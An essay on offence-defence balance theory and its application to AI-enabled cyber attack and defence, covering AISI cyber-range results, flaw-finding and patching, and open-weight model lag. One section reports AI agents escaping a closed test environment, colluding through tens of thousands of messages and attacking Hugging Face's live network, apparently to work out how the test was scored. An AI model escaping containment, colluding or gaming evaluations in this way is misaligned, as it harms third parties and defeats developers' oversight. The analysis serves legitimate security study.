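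### Spirals and deterrence

Whether a government should answer a rival's arming with firmness or concessions depends on why the rival is arming. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid, so firmness provokes it into arming more. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy, so concessions invite it to attack. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, because the dilemma explains how states that want only security can end up competing.

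Some invented payoffs show the difficulty. Firmness is worth 1 in either case, because it prevents an attack but costs an arms race.

| | Rival is afraid | Rival is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stand firm | 1 | 1 |
| Conciliate | 4 | −4 |

If the probability that the rival is greedy is *q*, conciliation has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 4 − 8*q*. Conciliation is better than firmness when *q* is below 3/8. Watching the rival arm doesn't help much in estimating *q*, because frightened and greedy states both arm.

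Governments have made both mistakes. Many in Britain came to believe that firmness had provoked a needless war in 1914, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited, legitimate grievances. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO alliance. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would prove that the Soviet Union was planning aggression, although a frightened Soviet government would have objected too.

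In the safest of the four worlds, a government doesn't have to guess whether its rival is greedy or fearful, because it can build strong defences that stop a greedy rival without frightening a fearful one. The choice between firmness and conciliation is hardest where attack is easy and nobody can tell it from defence.

### How a state can show peaceful intent

A peaceful state can try to change its rival's estimate of *q*, but promises alone do little. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argued that states can build trust through costly signals, gestures that would not be worth the sacrifice to a state that meant to exploit the other's trust.

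A gesture can show that a state is peaceful only if a greedy state would lose more by making it. Suppose the gesture would persuade a rival to hold back, and that this restraint is worth 2 to a peaceful state and 3 to a greedy one that plans to take advantage of it. Burning money can't separate the two, because any sum large enough to deter the greedy state (more than 3) would also deter the peaceful one. Scrapping tanks might separate them, because tanks can be worth more to a state that plans an invasion than to one that only wants to defend itself. If they are worth 4 to the first and 1 to the second, the peaceful state gains by scrapping them and the greedy state loses.

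Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The cuts made a surprise attack on western Europe harder but left the Soviet Union with its nuclear deterrent. A country that needed its tanks to survive could not have safely made such cuts. Such signals are therefore hardest to send when attack has the advantage, even though states need them most then.

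### Which world does general-purpose AI belong to?

General-purpose AI fits best in the top row of the table, where others can't tell attack from defence. The same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or for someone who wants to exploit it, and can also help an accountant with a spreadsheet. This is why both Anthropic, which presented Mythos as a help to defenders, and Zhou Hongyi, who saw it as a threat, could be right.

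States had this problem with software before such models existed. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that governments break into each other's networks partly to see attacks coming. A government that finds an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to watch or to prepare an attack.

Commercial use makes intentions even harder to read. Jervis observed that a new railway alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain it. A large data centre has an obvious commercial purpose, so building one reveals little about military plans. Giving one up would also be very expensive even for a government with no hostile plans, so doing so is a poor choice of costly signal for showing peaceful intentions.

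Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that having both civilian and military uses does not by itself rule out arms control. The hardest technologies to control are those whose military use is difficult to distinguish from civilian use and which are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would need so much access that they would learn other secrets. General-purpose AI increasingly has both features.

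The uses of an AI model can be easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the model itself. A government that reports a software flaw so that maintainers can fix it gives up the chance to exploit it, which is a greater sacrifice for a government planning attacks than for one that isn't. Reporting flaws resembles scrapping tanks in this respect, except that outsiders can count only the flaws a government reports, not those it keeps secret.

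AI belongs at the top left or the top right depending on whether it favours attack, but leaders may not wait to find out. If they believe that a rival with better AI could disable their defences, they have the same reasons to hurry whether or not they are right.

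## How the balance shifts as both sides grow more capable

AI is likely to make attackers and defenders more capable at about the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the two gains often don't cancel out. They study offence-defence scaling, meaning how the balance changes as both sides invest more or become more capable.

The offence-defence balance can shift as both sides spend more. Lynn-Jones's definition obscured this by implying that the ratio of the two sides' costs stays the same however much the defender spends. For example, half a border wall is nearly useless because invaders can walk round the end, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost, and the German army came that way in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible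 that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

### A thinly held border

Garfinkel and Dafoe first model an invasion. In their main example, a border has ten points where the attacker might strike, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local force to break through. At most one division can usefully fit at each point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and are easy targets for artillery. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can.

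Their formula gives these results when the two armies are the same size:

| Divisions on each side | Defending divisions at each point | Attacking divisions that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With one division each, the attacker sends its whole force to one point, loses 0.2 of a division defeating the 0.1 of a division defending it, and gets the rest through. With five divisions each, the attacker can attack five points at full strength but loses its entire force at each. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". An earlier and much more complex model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts this pattern.

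The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model fairly well. The Allies ran a long deception campaign, which forced the Germans to guard many stretches of coast, and then concentrated on five beaches. They still struggled, and troops became congested on Sword Beach. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have comfortably defended every plausible landing site. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might have been unable to land enough troops to achieve their aims.

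### One hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model is about zero-days. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *x*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds, which number 100*x*(1 − *x*) on average.

The last column of the table below is an illustration that does not come from their paper. It assumes that users install only half of the defender's fixes, so the attacker can use 100*x*(1 − 0.5*x*) flaws.

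| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

When *x* is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed. When *x* is high, the defender has found nearly every flaw the attacker has. If users install every fix, the attacker is best off at *x* = 0.5.

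If the defender installs only half of the fixes, the number of flaws the attacker can use keeps rising until both sides know about all 100. Slow patching therefore removes the later gain to defence. Installing 80 per cent of the fixes restores some of that gain, as the number of usable flaws peaks at about 31, when *x* is 0.625, and falls to 20 at *x* = 1. However, the attacker could also use 20 flaws when each side could find only a quarter of them.

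Assuming that half the fixes go uninstalled may not be too pessimistic, at least soon after release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

### Saturation, and why missiles are different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

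- A defender that fully covers a route can stop an attack along it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a route with poor cover.
- The attack succeeds overall if it gets through somewhere, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the second condition defensive saturation. The later gain to defence depends on it, and missile defence probably doesn't meet it. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, five missiles get through if ten are fired and fifty get through if a hundred are fired, so the ship is no harder to sink in the larger attack. To saturate the sky, the ship would have to surround itself with so many interceptors that they would interfere with and destroy one another. Defensive drones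 might do better, since they can hover, coordinate closely and each destroy several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

The approach described in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) works best for changes in quantity. The introduction of the dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, is the paper's example of a change in kind, whereas the later contest between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a change in quantity. The effect of a new kind of weapon is harder to predict because armies first have to learn how to use it, as they did with the tank. The approach covers AI that finds more flaws of familiar kinds, which is a change in quantity, but it would not cover AI that invents new kinds of attack.

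### How well the assumptions hold

The model of software flaws assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, argued in 2005 that the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, so defenders do little to disarm attackers by finding and fixing them. A later RAND Corporation study supported his argument, though not conclusively. But both studies predate today's AI tools. If attackers and defenders run similar models, they may find similar flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap favours the defender. A correlation of 0.5 between the two sides' discoveries would halve the number of usable flaws at every value of *x*, provided users install every fix.

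An attacker has a reason to look where the standard tools don't, which would reduce the overlap. The model also treats a flaw as harmless if both sides find it, but in practice the attacker may find it months earlier and use it before a patch exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledged that their model has only one round. They suspected that adding more would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

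The number of flaws isn't fixed either, because programmers add features and even their fixes can introduce new flaws. Murphy and Stone cite the researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably produce more, and more complex, software to defend, though it may also help people design safer systems. If the number of flaws doubled to 200, the attacker would have 18 usable flaws at *x* = 0.9 instead of 9. Each side would have to find more than 95 per cent of all flaws before the number of usable ones fell back to 9. So defence gains later only if defenders find most flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

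The assumption of equal access matters even more. If attackers can find 90 per cent of the flaws and defenders 50 per cent, attackers can use 45 per cent of them. If the percentages are reversed, attackers can use only 5 per cent.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's results for rising investment on both sides don't apply to a defender that fails to respond. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. These organisations have often escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. If AI can do the skilled work, attacking these organisations becomes worthwhile. Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to spend more only after suffering substantial damage.

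Defenders can also catch intruders after they get in. In the model from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the risk of a breach depends heavily on whether attackers get past each defence faster than defenders detect them. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of ten defences undetected, about one attack in 1,000 gets through them all. If faster tools raise that chance to 60 per cent, about one in 165 does. This is a large gain for an attacker that can make only a limited number of attempts, though the defender can offset it by adding four more defences.

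It's unclear which side AI will speed up more. But defenders can slow attacks down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so they may not be able to use all the speed AI gives them.

### When publishing helps defenders

Publishing research gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge at the same time, but they may not be equally able to use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publication helps misuse more than protection. They consider, among other factors, whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway and whether adequate defences are possible.

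A simplified calculation, not theirs, shows how the two factors interact. Suppose attackers who know a secret would do 100 units of harm to unprepared defenders. If the discoverer keeps quiet, attackers still find the secret with probability *k*, so the expected harm is 100*k*. If the discoverer publishes, attackers are certain to learn it, but the defenders' response reduces the harm to a share *m*, so the expected harm is 100*m*. Publication is therefore safer when *m* is less than *k*.

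For a software flaw, *m* may be low because one patch can protect millions of machines. If *m* is 0.2, publishing is safer whenever attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw themselves. Many discoveries are harder to defend against. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make a building's master key from one ordinary key and a few blanks, and a software update could not fix the locks. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could take far longer to counter, because someone has to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. In 1940 physicists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission, which could help someone build a bomb but offered little protection against one.

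AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about openness from the debate over software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned that publication might not favour defence in AI as it often does in software. A program that convincingly imitates voices, for instance, exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no patch can fix.

A discoverer can also tell only the defenders. If the defenders keep the secret, the expected harm in the example falls to 100*km*. With *k* at 0.5 and *m* at 0.2, that is 10 units, compared with 20 for publishing and 50 for silence. The harm is this low only if everyone who needs protection is told, which rarely happens with widely used software.

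### Building the defences first

The same reasoning applies to decisions about which technologies to develop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into the principle that governments and research funders should influence the relative timing of technologies, so that those that reduce risks arrive before those that create them, or at least sooner than they otherwise would.

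One way to do this is to fund defensive technologies, such as intrusion detection software, which reduce the danger from another technology without changing it. Another is to fund substitutes, which give similar benefits with less risk. For example, some programming languages prevent common memory errors that attackers exploit, so rewriting old software in them could remove many flaws before anyone has to find them. Governments took this approach with low-emission energy, which they sped up without waiting for fossil fuels to run out.

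Funders would need to predict what a technology will do and have enough influence over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, but forecasters have a poor record, as the misjudgements before 1914 show.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related strategy called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease and mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. He puts more emphasis than Sandbrink and colleagues on avoiding concentrated power. A defence that only works if one government or company controls the technology would leave everyone else dependent on it.

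Developers can also give defenders a capability before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In the 100-flaw example, suppose both sides start at *x* = 0.5, defenders get a tool that raises their *x* to 0.9, and attackers catch up later.

| Stage | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 25 | 37.5 |
| Only defenders have it | 5 | 27.5 |
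| Both have it | 9 | 49.5 |

A head start with the tool gets defenders past the dangerous middle of the curve if they patch quickly. If they patch slowly, it helps only until attackers have the tool too, after which defenders are worse off than before.

A head start also does little for defenders where attack is inherently easier. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI model for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building a defensive tool can also advance the offensive capability. A funder therefore has to estimate how soon attackers will get something similar and whether its own project will speed that up.

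### Has the balance ever changed much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will upset the balance, because earlier technologies do not seem to have done so. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither become dominant nor disappeared. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, as armies went from swords to air strikes, the share of the world's population killed in war each year fluctuated greatly but showed almost no long-run trend.

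His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack or defence easier may not change the balance of power much. *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made presidents much easier to kill, so the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any effective protection that cost less than the carrier.

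This is a good reason not to predict disaster just because an attack has become cheaper. But if a navy had to spend $5 billion protecting each carrier from $10,000 of drones, the balance would have shifted enormously towards offence even if the navy never lost a ship. Harm can therefore stay flat while defence becomes much more expensive. The argument also holds only if the defender sees the threat in time, can afford the protection and bears the losses itself. The Secret Service meets these conditions much better than a small company that holds other people's data.

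In a reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe (2024) points out that war deaths don't measure the balance, since strong defences can make wars longer and bloodier, as in 1914–18. He suggests looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units could have held 100,000 years ago. That is also weak evidence of the balance, since better government and transport help states grow too.

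O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. In the data Tabarrok uses, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several per century did afterwards. Another explanation, offered by a commenter, is that wars once devastated one region at a time, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. By one estimate, the English Civil War killed 4.5 per cent of the local population but barely affected the global death rate.

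Tabarrok was partly answering fears that an AI system might turn against humanity. O'Keefe argues that such a system might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. For example, it could make the air unbreathable, since it would not need to breathe.

His most important objection is that a temporary advantage can be decisive. Neighbours with better weapons have conquered or destroyed many societies, and defences that others developed later came too late to help them. Similarly, under offensive-then-defensive scaling, an attacker may do irreversible damage when defenders have found only half the flaws, even if they eventually find them all.

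## Cyber attack and defence with frontier AI

Much of the best evidence about whether AI favours attackers or defenders comes from computer networks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) thinks AI may have some of its earliest and largest effects there, partly because developers can easily generate training data by running experiments or having models practise against themselves.

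An intruder usually has to either find a flaw and write an exploit for it or steal a password, and then move from the first computer to the ones that hold something valuable. Defenders can fix the flaw before an intruder uses it, notice the intruder and shut them out, or rebuild their systems afterwards. AI speeds up some of these stages much more than others.

### Simulated intrusions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get in a cyber attack without human help, using simulated networks called cyber ranges, which are built for practising attack and defence. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The research computers are in a separate section, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and security software looks for signs of attack. Earlier ranges had a planted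 attack route for models to find, but Zero Energy has none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research section in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

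In April 2026 the best model, Mythos Preview, could only sometimes finish a much easier range called The Last Ones. The range has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI reported at the time that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

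| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Cooling Tower (undefended) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (undefended) | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (undefended) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
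| The Last Ones (undefended) | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |

AISI also tests models on a large set of shorter tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and that in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by almost three and the second by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

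It is hard to tell by how much, because the tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens.

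### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no security team watched the alerts, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. On the earlier ranges, models lost no points for setting off alarms. A company that employs people to watch its network around the clock might well notice something during a 15-hour attack.

Some of the other gaps also made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyber attacks, as well as a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise".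 So the results are much better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in from the internet.

In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget or a human expert steering the model could improve them. Zero Energy may also be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Real networks contain forgotten machines and employees who click on the wrong link.

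Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. That seems about right, although nobody yet knows, even roughly, how large the share is.

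### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to search for flaws, but a program's developer has some advantages. It has the source code, which attackers often lack, and it can search that code before releasing the program. The developer's fix also protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to exploit the flaw one target at a time.

AI can find software flaws and write fixes for many of them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and patched 11 of them. The average task cost about $152. Today's models are much more capable than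 the ones those systems used.

Finding flaws in well-protected products is harder. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, challenges models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the hardest challenges, graded "elite". Sol did better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty grades are rough, but Astra did much better than Sol in every category except elite.

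Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start in this kind of search, but maintainers still have to check each reported flaw and fix it. With PHP, finding an exploitable flaw took 12 days, and the patch came out 71 days later. An AI model could probably have drafted a patch in an afternoon. Checking that the patch doesn't break any of the millions of websites that depend on PHP takes longer, as does coordinating the release.

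AI probably helps defenders at least as much as attackers at this stage if the software's maker can act on the results. Attackers get nearly all the benefit when the maker has gone out of business or no longer supports the product.

### Exploits and patches

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old program with the new one, identify the flaw and write an exploit for machines that still lack the patch. This used to take skilled people weeks. Google's security company Mandiant found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the flaw's first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models could do much of this work, so AI is speeding up a trend that had already left defenders little time.

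Defenders can't speed up as easily as attackers. Lohn lists the need for reliability and greater bureaucracy among the nine disadvantages that earlier writers had found for defenders. A criminal whose exploit crashes its target can try another target, but a patch that crashes a hospital's records system may harm patients, so the hospital tests it first and waits for a quiet night to install it. AI can help with the testing, but the hospital still has to wait until it is less busy.

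Suppose attackers used to need 5 days after a patch to write an exploit, and AI cuts this to 1 day.

| Time taken to install the patch | Days at risk before | Days at risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 0 | 1 |
| 14 days | 9 | 13 |
| Never installed | All but the first 5 | All but the first |

An organisation that installs patches within 12 hours is no worse off than before, but one that takes two days is no longer safe. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", though most businesses in the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of applying updates within two weeks. Attackers gain most clearly at this stage, and they gain most against organisations that were already slow to patch.

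Patches also don't protect against stolen passwords. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that four routes accounted for 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing (tricking people with fake messages), misuse of real accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. AI makes each of these cheaper to attempt. For example, it can write a fluent, personal message to every employee of a company for very little money. But the best defences against phishing don't require AI. Passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on the user's device, don't work on a fake website, however convincing the message is.

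### Inside the network

An intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network. The defender chose its layout, can watch the traffic and can put decoys in the intruder's path. Lohn counts these among the defender's nine advantages. Zero Energy suggests that AI reduces at least the first of these advantages, since the models worked out an unfamiliar network without a guide.

A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. Suppose a security team has a 5 per cent chance of spotting an intruder in any given hour. An intruder that needs 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra typically did, escapes notice 11 per cent of the time (0.95^42.6). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, this rises to 45 per cent. To bring it back down to 11 per cent, the team would need a 13 per cent chance of spotting the intruder each hour. A faster attack may also be easier to spot in any given hour, so the true effect of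 speed is probably smaller.

AI could plausibly raise the hourly chance by that much, because security teams spend so much time on false alarms. If a company gets 1,000 false alarms a day and each takes ten minutes to check, it needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. Most companies have fewer, so they ignore many alarms. A model that could correctly dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms would leave about one person's work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists detection and investigation as one of three ways AI can help defenders, along with strengthening systems beforehand and automating the response.

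Automatic responses are harder to trust. A system can cut off a suspicious computer in a second, but if that computer belongs to a surgeon, the response itself could cause harm. An attacker might even trigger false alarms to make a company shut down its own network.

If nobody stops the intruder, the organisation has to rebuild. AI can help work out what the intruder changed, but it can't restore records that nobody backed up. Good backups take away much of a criminal's power to demand a ransom for locked files, but they don't help against a spy who has already copied the files.

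### A direct contest

Few studies have tested AI attack and defence against each other on the same machines. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes matches between two teams of AI agents, in which each team had to defend a computer while attacking the other team's identical one. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

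| Outcome | Share of 46 |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and all services stayed available | 23.9% |
| It did both, and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders did significantly better than attackers on the loosest measure of defence. They found no statistically significant difference on the two stricter measures, and they present this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers.

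That doesn't show that the two sides are equal. With only 46 results for each, the gap between 28.3 and 15.2 per cent is consistent with anything from a small advantage for defenders to a lead of about 30 points for attackers. The strictest measure is also odd, because it doesn't count a machine as defended unless the agent patched something, even if no attacker got in. Nobody broke into 33 of the 46 machines, though often because the attackers were not very good.

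Perhaps the most useful finding is that only 11 of the 25 defending agents that patched something kept every service available throughout. This fits the argument that having to keep systems running slows defenders down.

The defending agents started with full control of their machines, and the attackers knew only an address, which is roughly the situation in real attacks. But Claude Sonnet 4 is far weaker than the Astra models, and 15 minutes is a short time. Some of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents and would benefit if defenders bought more of it.

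### The Hugging Face intrusion

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in what was meant to be a closed environment, but they found new flaws and got out. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells cyber security, but OpenAI has also said that its agents were probably responsible.

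After an investigation, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. They were supposed to work separately, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so it detected the attack within five days of its start. Mandiant put the worldwide median time to detect an intruder at 11 days in 2024. But 700 agents attacking at once are probably easier to notice than one patient intruder, so the fast detection may not generalise to other attacks.

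OpenAI was slower, working out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It later paused some of its training. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can in principle see an attack as it happens and switch the model off. This extra layer of defence wasn't available against most earlier attack tools, but in this case it failed to stop the attack before the damage was done.

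The intrusion addresses one objection to the ranges, since the target was a live network with real defenders. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Companies disclose break-ins, but hardly anyone reports an AI agent's failed attempts.

### When anyone can download the model

Restricting access to the best models protects people only until attackers can get similar ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall the copies.

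In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on the cyber ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate that its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

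Test scores give a more confusing picture. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American test in which the top American models averaged 76.2. But when the testing company Vals ran models on simulated company networks, an open model from DeepSeek scored 73 per cent and OpenAI's best restricted cyber model 81, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Vals gave the models multi-step instructions, which may have hidden differences in how well they plan for themselves. A large gap in scores can also correspond to a short lag in time if the best models have just improved sharply.

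Such a jump happened in April 2026, and AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open models will make the same jump. If the delay stays the same, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable models to become available during 2027.

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress. The price matters most to attackers who try thousands of targets and expect to fail at nearly all of them. Defenders save money too, and a small company that can't get approval to use a restricted model can run an open one.

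Four to seven months is long enough to be useful for software that somebody maintains. PHP's 71 days from discovery to patch would fit within that time, but replacing a water company's control systems would take longer. Those systems may have been in place for 20 years and weren't designed to connect to the internet.

### Which defenders gain, and when

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber attack has the advantage, nine that defence has it, and 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict. He considered how AI might change each of them and identified 44 separate effects. Some help attackers and some help defenders, and he concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence.

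Several of the arguments that seem to contradict each other are compatible. For example, an attacker can need only one success and still have to get through every defence. Suppose a company has a thousand computers and several layers of protection around its secrets. An intruder can start from any of the computers but must then pass every layer. AI makes it easier to try all thousand computers, and it may also make it easier for the company to add a layer.

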